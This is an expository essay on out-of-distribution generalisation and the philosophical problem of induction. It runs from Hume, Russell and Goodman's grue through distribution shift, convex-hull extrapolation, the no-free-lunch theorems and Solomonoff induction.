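# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the limits of induction

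## Induction, and what it means to go beyond the data

Induction is inference from the observed to the unobserved. Someone who has eaten many loaves of bread and expects the next one to nourish them is reasoning inductively, and so is a physician who prescribes a drug because it helped earlier patients. A computer program that learns from labelled photographs does something similar when it labels new ones. The observations behind such a prediction are its training data, a term from machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from examples.

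Out-of-distribution generalisation means generalising to cases that arise under different conditions from the training data, such as in another hospital or another decade. Philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century whether anything justifies induction. Statisticians and computer scientists have asked a narrower question, which is how much to trust a prediction once conditions change. Economists face the same difficulty when they predict what people will choose from a set that includes a new option.

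### Hume's argument

David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what entitles anyone to pass from "bread of this appearance has always nourished me" to "the next piece will nourish me too". He did not doubt that people make the inference. He wanted to see the reasoning that joins the two statements, and he argued that no such reasoning exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction* sets the argument out premise by premise. Slightly condensed, it runs:

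1. Every argument is either demonstrative, working by reason alone as mathematics does, or probable, resting on something learned from experience.
2. The inference about bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Commentators call this the Uniformity Principle.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody could deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the Uniformity Principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument establishes it.
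5. Every probable argument already presupposes the Uniformity Principle, so a probable argument for it would go in a circle, and a circular argument establishes nothing.
6. No argument therefore supports the principle, and without one no chain of reasoning leads from the loaves already eaten to the next loaf.
7. An inference with no such chain of reasoning behind it lacks justification.

For the fourth step, Hume imagined a body that falls from the clouds and is like snow in every way except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. This is odd but not contradictory, and pure reason can rule out only contradictions.

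The fifth step answers the common reply that induction has worked so far. In the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) argued that this reply assumes the principle it is meant to support. Past experience shows only that "past futures" resembled what came before them, and we need that principle to infer that future futures will do the same. Russell added that inferences about the past depend on it too, as when a geologist applies today's laws to rocks that formed before anyone could observe them.

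Scholars dispute several of the steps. If "demonstrative" just means "deductive", the third step is false, because a valid deduction from premises that might have been false can have a conclusion that might have been false. One could then deduce that the future will resemble the past from some suitable fact about the world, but the problem would return when we asked how we know that fact. The Stanford entry avoids this objection by reading "demonstrative" as covering all reasoning that does not rely on observation.

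The seventh step may not be Hume's. The historians of philosophy Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that habit rather than reasoning produces our expectations. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked whether the understanding or the imagination produces the inference, and wrote only that *if* reason did, it would have to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He also thought that habit serves us rather well. Still, most readers have taken the argument as sceptical, and that version does not depend on the Uniformity Principle, which some critics find too vague to be useful. The argument can instead be made directly about the next loaf of bread, since no contradiction follows if it fails to nourish, and any appeal to earlier loaves assumes that they are a guide to this one.

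### When the new case is unlike the old

This argument applies regardless of how similar the cases are, as much to the tenth loaf of a batch as to a fruit that nobody has ever tasted. In practice, people accept the Uniformity Principle and act on it.

Even if like causes always have like effects, a forecaster must still judge whether the new case is like the earlier ones in the respects that matter. Hume wrote that new objects may be "only in appearance similar". A prediction about an unlike case therefore needs a further premise, that the differences do not affect the outcome. This premise concerns particular things, such as bread, drugs or interest rates, and it can be false even in a perfectly uniform world.

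Hume saw that the support for a prediction weakens by degrees. He wrote in *Of the probability of causes* that an observation "loses of its force" as we carry it over to cases that do not exactly resemble the original. Philo, a character in Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, illustrates this with the circulation of the blood. Having found it in some human beings, we have no doubt that it takes place in others, such as Titius and Maevius. Finding it in frogs and fishes gives us a strong presumption that it takes place in human beings. The inference from the blood of animals to the sap of plants is much weaker, and Philo remarks that the people who drew it turned out to be wrong. He says that "every alteration of circumstances occasions a doubt concerning the event", and that only new experiments can show that the alteration was of no importance. He cannot see how an argument from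 experience could get started for things without any parallel, such as the origin of a universe.

Philo sensibly holds that the evidence weakens in proportion as the cases become less similar, but he gives no way to measure similarity or to tell which changes matter.

In Russell's best-known example of how induction can fail, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him. One day he wrings its neck instead. Russell observed that the chicken would have benefited from a more refined view of the uniformity of nature.

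The last morning was like the others in everything the chicken had to go on, with the same yard, the same man and the same hour. The difference was that the chicken had by then grown fat enough to eat. Nothing irregular happened. The farmer followed one policy throughout, which was to feed the chicken until it was ready and then kill it, and this policy gave different results at different weights. More mornings of the same sort would not have helped, as the chicken had more evidence on the day its prediction failed than on any day before.

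Russell thought such expectations could still be reasonable, because probability is always relative to the data one has. Someone who has seen many white swans may reason soundly to the conclusion that all swans are white, and be wrong. A person who also knows that colour varies a great deal within animal species should be more cautious. Russell added that science deals with the problem by looking for rules with fewer exceptions. Balloons are an exception to the rule that unsupported bodies fall, but the laws of motion and gravitation cover both balloons and falling stones. But we still rely on induction to believe that these laws will continue to hold.

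### Distributions, and how they change

Statisticians have terms for how the new cases differ from the old. They describe each case by its *features*, the attributes someone has chosen to record, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. X stands for the features and Y for the right answer, which is to be predicted. A *distribution* gives the probabilities of different cases and their right answers. Its *support* is the set of cases that could have occurred. For one roll of an ordinary die, the distribution gives each face a probability of one sixth, and the support is the whole numbers from one to six, so a seven lies outside it.

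Observations are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and none affects the others. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d., but temperatures on successive days are not, because a hot day makes the next day more likely to be hot. The assumption that the training data and the new cases are all i.i.d. draws from one distribution is a statistical version of the Uniformity Principle, and most standard guarantees about learning from data depend on it.

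When the assumption fails because the distribution has changed, the change is called a *distribution shift* (or dataset shift). *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this as any change in the joint probabilities of X and Y. New cases are then *out of distribution*, which in the strong sense means that they lie outside the support of the training data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses a common classification of shifts, based on what changes and what stays fixed.

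| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for feature) | how often each X turns up | the probability of each Y given X | Richer people start applying to a bank for loans, but at any given income the same share repay. |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift | how often each Y turns up | the probability of each X given Y | Flu becomes more common in winter, but people with flu have the same symptoms as in summer. |
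| Concept shift | the relation between X and Y | nothing in particular | In a recession, people with the same income as before repay less often. |

Covariate shift is easy to confuse with concept shift. A lending rule that correctly predicts borrowers' risk at every income will stay correct however many richer people apply. If it stops working, the risk at a given income has changed, which is concept shift. Yet *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives as an example of covariate shift a country where wages rise and an old rule for judging borrowers by income slowly stops working.

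Covariate shift and label shift are comparatively tractable because, as *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out, one set of conditional probabilities stays fixed in each. Each assumption is in effect a small uniformity principle, and a forecaster has to choose between them. Suppose 20 per cent of a clinic's patients have flu, and 90 per cent of those with flu cough, as do 10 per cent of the others. Then 26 per cent of all patients cough, and 69 per cent of the coughers have flu. A month later, half of the patients are coughing, and nobody has tested them yet. Under label shift, the rates of coughing among patients with and without flu are unchanged, so flu must have risen to 50 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5), and 90 per cent of the coughers now have it. Under covariate shift, 69 per cent of the coughers and about 3 per cent of the rest still have flu, which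 makes 36 per cent of all patients.

The count of coughs is consistent with both explanations. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Some changes satisfy both definitions. If every flu patient coughed and nobody else did, a rise in flu would change neither the probability of coughing given flu nor the probability of flu given coughing. To exclude this overlap, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) counts a change as covariate shift only if the probabilities of X given Y also change.

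Under label shift, anyone who knows the new frequency of flu can correct the old predictions with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Concept shift has no such general correction because, as *Shift Happens* notes, the relation between features and answer has changed in an unknown way.

### Three ways of being outside the data

A new case can lie beyond the data in different ways. For example, suppose a baker keeps records of how her loaves turn out. Her standard loaf bakes at 200 degrees for 40 minutes. She has tried temperatures from 180 to 220 degrees, always for 40 minutes, and times from 30 to 50 minutes, always at 200 degrees.

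She may ask about a loaf baked at 260 degrees, which is outside the range she has observed. She may ask about 220 degrees for 50 minutes, when her records include both figures but never together. Or she may move to a village high in the mountains, which changes the altitude, a feature that never varied in her data.

Each question requires a different assumption. For the hotter oven, she must assume that the pattern between 180 and 220 degrees continues up to 260. For the new combination, it would be enough to assume that the effects of heat and time add up, but this is doubtful because a loaf that can withstand either change alone may burn under both. For the mountain village, her records do not help, because they are equally consistent with altitude mattering a great deal and not mattering. Another thousand loaves from the old bakery would not change this. She needs knowledge from another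 source, such as the fact that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude.

A short calculation shows how little the data constrain a prediction beyond their range. Call any rule that gives a prediction for every possible case, observed or not, a *hypothesis*. Take four observations in which y equals x, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two hypotheses:

- y = x
- y = x + 0.01·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)

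At each of the four observed points, one factor of the second rule's added term is zero, so the rules agree exactly. Between 0 and 3, the product x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) stays within 1 of zero, so the rules never differ by more than 0.01. Beyond 3, all four factors grow, so the gap between the rules keeps widening.

| x | first rule | second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.506 |
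| 4 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.4 |

Suppose a rule exactly fits four observations, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and predicts 10 at x = 10. Adding 0.01 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives a second rule that fits them equally well, because the product is zero at all four points. At x = 10 the product is 5,040, so the second rule predicts 60.4, which is 50.4 higher. More observations between 0 and 3 would not distinguish the rules unless the instrument could measure to the hundredth. The multiplier is also arbitrary. Using −0.01 gives a prediction of −40.4, and other multipliers can give any prediction at x = 10 while still matching the four observations exactly.

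*Interpolation* is prediction between observed cases, and *extrapolation* is prediction outside their range. Interpolation needs an assumption too, even though the example makes it look safe. Replacing the 0.01 with 100 gives a rule that still passes through all four points but differs from the straight line by as much as 100 between them. A prediction at x = 1.5 therefore relies on the assumption that the true rule does not vary that sharply over short distances. This modest assumption gives real support to predictions inside the range but very little at x = 10.

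The baker's other two questions have the same structure. She can add any multiple of (temperature − 200) × (time − 40) to her rule without changing how well it fits her records, because at least one of the two factors was zero for every recorded loaf. She can also add any multiple of the difference in altitude from her old bakery, because that difference was zero for every recorded loaf.

### Outside with respect to which variables?

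The baker's question about altitude arose only because someone thought of altitude. Her records also give no evidence about whether the phase of the moon matters, or whether the date does, since every loaf in them was baked in the past. The philosopher David Corfield starts from this point in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter in a book on dataset shift. Philosophers use "projection" to mean extending an observed regularity to new cases. Corfield claims that if time or place counts as an input, every projection to other times or places involves covariate shift. With time, for example, the training data contain only past dates and the new case has a later one. Hume made the same observation in different terms when he wrote that experience informs us directly only about the objects and the period it covered.

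So whether a case is "outside the data" depends on how it is described. Corfield's example is handwritten digits, a standard exercise for learning programs. People chose to photograph the digits, divide the photographs into pixels, centre them, and discard any record of who wrote each one and with what pen. Those choices determined what could later show up as a shift. If the records had included the type of pen, a change of pen would have counted as covariate shift. Without that information, the same change may appear as an unexplained change in the relation between image and digit. The choice of features also affects whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift. In the recession example, if a bank adds "state of the economy" to its features, what had counted as a changed rule becomes an old rule, based on income and the economy together, applied to a state of the economy the bank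 has never seen.

Redescribing the data can also remove a shift. Suppose that the top left pixel of the digit images has no bearing on which digit they show, and that it is dark in 80 per cent of the training images but only 20 per cent of the new ones. This is formally a large shift, but the sensible response is to drop the pixel, which removes it. Corfield's other case is predicting how people will like film Y. In the training data most people either love or hate film X, with no visible effect on their opinion of Y, while in the new data many are indifferent to X. Before ignoring X as we did the pixel, we would want to know something about the films.

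There is no mechanical test for a good redescription. It isn't enough to map the features onto a smaller set on which the old and new cases have similar distributions, because a mapping that sends every case to a single point does this perfectly and discards everything a prediction could use. Cases that the mapping groups together must also have roughly the same answers, which can't be checked for the new cases because their answers aren't yet known. Keeping all the features fails too if old and new cases carry different tags and the method treats different tags as far apart, since it can then learn nothing from the old cases about the new ones.

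Corfield concludes that background knowledge does the work. Before his first visit to Canada he expected the snow to be like Europe's, and expected to hear the word "dude" more or less often than at home. Nothing in a table of European observations marks snow as the thing that travels. (Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which Corfield goes on to discuss, presses the same difficulty on the choice of predicates.)

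Corfield also questions the word "distribution", because it suggests a stable random process, like a machine that tosses coins. It may not make sense to say that Tolstoy's novels came from a distribution. Some probability theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, held that distributions express a person's beliefs and do not exist in the world. On that view, saying that the distribution has shifted means that one is no longer willing to treat the old and new cases as interchangeable. Corfield keeps the ordinary usage, as most of the literature does, but the alternative makes it clearer that someone has to make this judgement.

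### The convex-hull definition

One attempt to remove the judgement uses geometry. Treat each case as a point, with one dimension for each feature. The *convex hull* of the data is the smallest region that contains all the points and has no dents or holes. For one feature it is the range from the lowest observation to the highest, and for two it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted this definition and remarked that the machine-learning literature seemed to contain no earlier one. The definition works well for the baker, since 260 degrees, 220 degrees for 50 minutes, and the mountain village all fall outside the hull of her records and so count as extrapolation.

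The convex-hull test for interpolation breaks down when the data have many features. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Suppose N data points and one new point are drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, but taken as a guide it implies that about 11 trillion observations are needed at 100 dimensions, and more than 10^100 at 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit.

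A point lies outside the hull if some weighted sum of the features is higher for that point than for every case in the data. Such a sum is hard to find with two features but nearly always exists with hundreds. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls testing whether a point is inside the hull "ultimately useless" when the features outnumber the observations. The data then lie in a flat slice of the space, and a new point almost never falls exactly in that slice.

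Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images as they included more pixels, using three standard collections of handwritten digits, small colour photographs and larger photographs. The share fell exponentially and was negligible long before they reached whole images. They then replaced the pixels with the 512 internal features that a trained neural network (a program of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are set by training) computes from an image. With ten randomly chosen features, between 90 and 95 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull. With twenty, the share was between 21 and 52 per cent, and with thirty, it was 14 per cent for the digits and one per cent or less for the photographs.

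Balestriero and colleagues infer that the models now in use are extrapolating and that, since they perform well, extrapolation is nothing to avoid. But the test images in these collections come from the same sources as the training images, under unchanged conditions. The definition counts practically every new image as extrapolation, even one from an unchanged source, so it does not pick out the cases that worried Hume. It would put the chicken's last morning in the same category as all the others. The definition also fails in the opposite direction. If all the data lie on a ring, the middle of the ring is inside the hull, though no case could have occurred there. Good performance outside the hull is thus no evidence of good performance outside the support. Balestriero and colleagues themselves end by asking for a better geometrical definition that tracks how well predictions hold up.

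Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had measured in the wrong space. He illustrates this with two artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly at its own place along a line. On the line, predicting at a test point between two training points is interpolation. But if the same three points are plotted by the responses of the two neurons, the line becomes a curve, and the test point lies off the straight segment between the training points and hence outside their hull. To undo this bending, he trained a second network to compress the 128 internal features of an image classifier to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuild them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in a space that small nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training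 images.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this. In their experiments, having data lie along a simple curve does not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. They also showed that popular methods for drawing data in two dimensions can make points look surrounded when every one of them is outside the hull of the rest. The two sides mostly agree about the geometry but disagree about which description of an image should count, and computing a hull cannot settle that disagreement.

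Bonnasse-Gahot's second finding comes closer to providing a better measure. With 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell outside the hull, but being outside was an unreliable guide to whether an image would be misclassified. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better guide. Images far from any training image were more often misclassified, even inside the hull, while images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. This is roughly what Philo would have expected, with a measured distance in place of "similarity". However, Bonnasse-Gahot tested small networks on two collections of easy images, and for the weakest networks some of his distance measures failed to show the pattern.

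The number still depends on the features used to compute it. Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance using features that his networks had learned in order to tell the same images apart, and those features may not be the ones that matter for a different question or under changed conditions. Two loaves that the baker made in the same way, ten years apart, are close together if she leaves the date out of her records, but far apart if she includes it and gives it enough weight.

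## Why the data do not choose between rival extrapolations

Many rules fit any finite set of observations, just as the line and the curve both fitted the same four points. Most people would call the straight line sensible and the curve contrived. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what makes a rule contrived, and the question proved hard to answer without relying on one's existing habits of description.

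### Grue and bleen

Goodman published his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), after raising the problem in an article of 1946. Choose a future moment t, say the start of 2030, and define two new words:

- An object is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

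Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because it was examined before t and is green. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. The first hypothesis implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

In Goodman's version of grue, a grue emerald that a miner digs up in 2031 was blue all along, and a green one in a museum stays green, so no emerald changes colour. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) uses a common variant in which grue things are green until 2030 and blue afterwards. One can object to this variant that stones don't change colour without a cause, but that objection doesn't work against Goodman's version.

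A more natural complaint is that "grue" is a patchwork with a date sewn into it, while "green" is a plain description. Goodman's answer was to imagine people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define ours as follows:

- An object is *green* if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.
- An object is *blue* if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before t and it is grue.

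These definitions are correct, and they mention t just as often as ours do. To these speakers, "green" is the word that has to be defined by combining two others. Whether a word's definition mentions a date therefore depends on which words one starts from.

Green and grue still differ in one way: people can see that a stone is green without knowing when it was first examined, but they can't see that it is grue without knowing this. That difference is a fact about human vision. To conclude from it that unexamined emeralds are green rather than blue, we would need to assume that the properties we easily recognise are the ones that carry over to new cases, which is another induction.

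Goodman called a property *projectable* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. His riddle is to explain why green is projectable and grue is not. The riddle would remain even if someone had answered Hume by justifying the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because a blue emerald after t would also resemble the earlier emeralds in that all of them are grue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore treat the riddle as a problem about describing induction, separate from the problem of justifying it.

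The riddle is easy to reproduce in a computer. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a neural network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, where the top left pixel of every training image happens to be red. The network is then given a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. The rule "label the animal correctly" fits the training data perfectly, but so does the rule "label the animal correctly if the pixel is red, and give the opposite label if it is yellow". A network can represent the second rule almost as easily as the first. The training images do not exclude the second rule, even though nobody expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel.

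### Three replies

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is much better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but conflict over new cases, Goodman's rule is to drop the one with the less entrenched terms. A new term can still inherit entrenchment from an older, more general one.

The criterion here is how often people have used a term to make predictions. It could not have been how often they were right, because every correct prediction anyone made with "green" before t would have been just as correct with "grue".

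Entrenchment is a plausible account of how people choose between hypotheses, and Goodman thought that no deeper justification was available. He held that we justify rules of inference and the inferences we accept by checking them against each other. But a predicate's entrenchment gives no reason to expect future emeralds to fit it. A community that had always said "grue" instead of "green" should, by Goodman's rule, predict blue emeralds. The problem is worst when conditions change, because the vocabulary became entrenched through use under the old conditions.

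W. V. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) appeals instead to nature, where some classes of things, such as samples of copper, belong together and others, such as the grue things, do not. On this view, induction works for natural kinds, the classes that do belong together. Copper's atomic structure, for example, gives a reason to expect that a melting point measured in one sample will hold for the next. Quine also explained why people tend to notice the right classes. Natural selection favoured creatures whose sense of similarity led them to true predictions, because the others tended to die before they could reproduce.

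However, all our ancestors lived before t. A creature that expected green emeralds and one that expected grue emeralds would have behaved identically throughout, so selection could not have favoured either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows the same thing with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has a fixed rule that gives one of 19 responses to each of 19 situations, and it dies if it responds wrongly. After three days, each with a different situation, every survivor has the right response to all three. If all possible rules were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to a fourth situation, which is no better than chance. Selection on old situations helps with new ones only if suitable rules were already more common than others in the original population.

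Even if we can recognise natural kinds, knowing that a new sample belongs to the same kind does not settle how far a particular regularity extends. Copper is a clear example of a natural kind, but a formula for its electrical resistance fitted between 0 and 100°C will fail at 1,100°C, where copper is liquid.

The third reply appeals to *simplicity*: we should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a rule often called Occam's razor. This favours "green" because it ignores the date, and Aaronson and colleagues develop the idea by preferring rules that depend on few features. But the grue speaker can say the same about "grue", because a count of features or words depends on the vocabulary used.

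Simplicity also has a mixed record outside the range of the data. For centuries people used the simplest rule for combining speeds, which is to add them, so that a ball thrown forward at speed v on a ship moving at speed u travels at u + v. According to relativity the result is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the speeds of ships and balls the difference was too small for any instrument to detect, and in 1700 the longer formula would have seemed needlessly complicated. When u and v are both half the speed of light, the old rule gives c and the correct one gives 0.8c. A defender of simplicity can reply that relativity is the simpler theory overall, once one includes what physicists know about light. That may be so, but relativity came to look simpler only after physicists had evidence from outside the old range.

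### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a learner has no preference among rules. David Wolpert studied this case in the 1990s for supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the right answers. His results became known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a small example that can be worked out by counting. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner must predict which kinds are tasty.

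A rule assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose someone has tried five kinds. The three hot ones were tasty, and the two cold ones, both dull, were not. The three untried kinds are all bright. One is hot and smelly, one is cold and odourless, and one is cold and smelly. The five results fit 2³ = 8 rules, one for each way of labelling the three untried kinds.

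One learner predicts, as before, that hot bowls are tasty and cold ones are not. A second, the contrarian, predicts the opposite for every untried bowl. The last two columns show how many of the three untried kinds each learner gets right if that row's rule is true.

| Hot, bright, smelly | Cold, bright, odourless | Cold, bright, smelly | First learner | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 1 | 2 |
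| tasty | tasty | not | 2 | 1 |
| tasty | not | tasty | 2 | 1 |
| tasty | not | not | 3 | 0 |
| not | tasty | tasty | 0 | 3 |
| not | tasty | not | 1 | 2 |
| not | not | tasty | 1 | 2 |
| not | not | not | 2 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 12, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other way of predicting would have the same average, because exactly four of the eight rules make any given untried bowl tasty. More data would not help, because even after a learner had tried seven kinds of bowl, two rules would remain, and any prediction about the eighth kind would be wrong under one of them.

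The fifth row is the oatmeal version of grue. Under that rule, a bowl is tasty if it is already tried and hot, or not yet tried and cold. Lauc (2020) argues in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* that the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle, and the table largely supports him. The theorems also average over all the rivals, which Goodman did not need to do.

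Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Cross-validation, for example, is a standard procedure in which a researcher holds back part of the data and chooses the method that predicts it best. Wolpert argued that it is no more justified than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst. His theorem concerns only errors on cases absent from the training data, whereas most of learning theory measures errors over all cases, including those in the training data. He considered his measure more natural, and it clearly is for someone asking about unfamiliar cases.

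### What the averaging assumes

Averaging over the eight rules treats them as equally probable, which is a strong assumption even though it looks like a neutral way to express ignorance. If all 256 rules are equally probable at the start, then each kind of bowl is in effect an independent toss of a fair coin, and five tosses give no information about the sixth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, which concluded that learning is by definition impossible in such a universe, so it is not surprising that all learners do equally well there.

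Wolpert replied to this objection that one could also average over all the ways of weighting the rules, and that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Anyone who prefers an algorithm must therefore show that the actual weighting suits it. Several critics accepted this burden and answered that the real world is plainly regular. Wolpert had himself given that regularity as the reason some algorithms do better in practice, but he was asking for a justification that did not depend on experience.

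Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own position, because treating all weightings as equal raises the same question one level up. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations. If the probabilities are someone's beliefs, that person need not hold uniform ones, and if they are physical chances, we have no account of the process that produces them. Learning theory usually starts from i.i.d. sampling from one unknown distribution, which doesn't require probabilities over learning situations.

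This seems right as a criticism of the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. But it does not apply to a weaker theorem, because that theorem uses no average. Under this theorem, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version, where the data cover at most half of the possible cases, every algorithm has an expected error above a quarter in some situation where another algorithm makes no errors.

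So every learner needs an *inductive bias*, something that makes it favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose making this bias explicit. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One such algorithm picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. We can reasonably ask it to do as well as possible relative to the candidates, and learning theory proves that, by this standard, picking the candidate with the fewest training errors is a better policy than picking the one with the most. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise defends a justification relative to a set of candidates but denies that any set has an absolute justification.

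In the oatmeal case, suppose the user states that tastiness depends on at most one of the three features. Only eight of the 256 rules meet this condition: two that give every bowl the same answer, and two each for temperature, colour and smell. The five bowls rule out all of these except "hot bowls are tasty", which settles the predictions for the other three bowls. If the stated condition is true, all three predictions are correct. If instead brightness and smell together spoil a hot bowl, the learner will wrongly predict that the hot, bright, smelly bowl is tasty, even though its reasoning was just as good.

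With this proposal we can work out what to expect from an algorithm, but not which candidates to give it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and they deny that anyone needs a general principle that the world is suited to induction. Like John Norton, who grounds inductions in facts about their particular subject, they think the justification has to be local. But a prediction outside the range of the data depends mostly on the local assumption, which we often could not have tested with those data.

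Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to a learner who chooses a bias by noting which biases worked on earlier problems. If we treat each past problem, with its complete solution, as a single observation, then after any number of solved problems the next one may have any solution, and equally many ways of continuing the series lead to each. The past success of a bias is evidence about the next problem only for someone who already expects problems to resemble one another. The same reasoning counts against relying on entrenchment alone.

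### Is there a universal measure of simplicity?

Solomonoff induction, a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, comes closest to a bias that nobody has to choose. It defines "simple" as "short to write as a computer program". The method uses every program that could produce the data seen so far when run on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A program of length n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The prediction is a weighted vote of all these programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, quotes a textbook suggesting that the theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction.

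Theorems support the claim. If a computable process generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Their total score is also never much worse than that of any rival that a computer can run. Under the standard scoring rule, a forecast that gave probability p to the observed outcome has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. If the rival has weight w in Solomonoff's combined forecast, the combined forecast gives the observed sequence at least w times the probability that the rival gave it. Taking logarithms shows that its total loss exceeds the rival's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence runs. For a rival with a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most ten bits in total.

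Giving shorter programs more weight also seems at first to solve the grue problem. In an ordinary programming language, the program for "always green" is short, while the program for "green before t, blue otherwise" must also contain t, and the extra bits reduce its weight.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal computer. Defenders appeal to the *invariance theorem*. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, the length of the translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) therefore describes the choice of computer as largely insignificant, and proposes to count as predictions of the theory only those that every universal computer shares.

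The constant can be arbitrarily large. Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that, for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them in that order, and that no finite amount of data prevents this. He adds that no language is simplest in itself. Each describes its own programs directly but needs a translator for those of other languages, so each is simplest by its own measure. Green and grue are symmetric in the same way. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a starker result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, that any way of acting can count as optimal for some choice of universal computer. The paper offers only a partial answer to which computers are "natural".

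Observations made before t don't change the odds between green and grue. Suppose that in our language the shortest program for green emeralds is ten bits shorter than the one for grue. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of green. Both programs predict every observation before t correctly, so the odds are the same after a million emeralds. In a language where the grue program is ten bits shorter, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of grue and also stay there. The theorem about total loss holds for both languages. If emeralds are green, someone using the second language may lose about ten bits on the first emerald after t and then recover quickly. That loss is negligible when averaged over an endless sequence, but it matters to someone who has only that one prediction to make.

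Another difficulty is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, a point that goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. A computer can generate this sequence by working out at each step which symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, and writing that symbol next, or either one if the probabilities are equal. Any working method can therefore only approximate Solomonoff's, and Sterkenburg observes that every working method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer. He concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal has little content, and that researchers would do better to study the particular biases of their methods.

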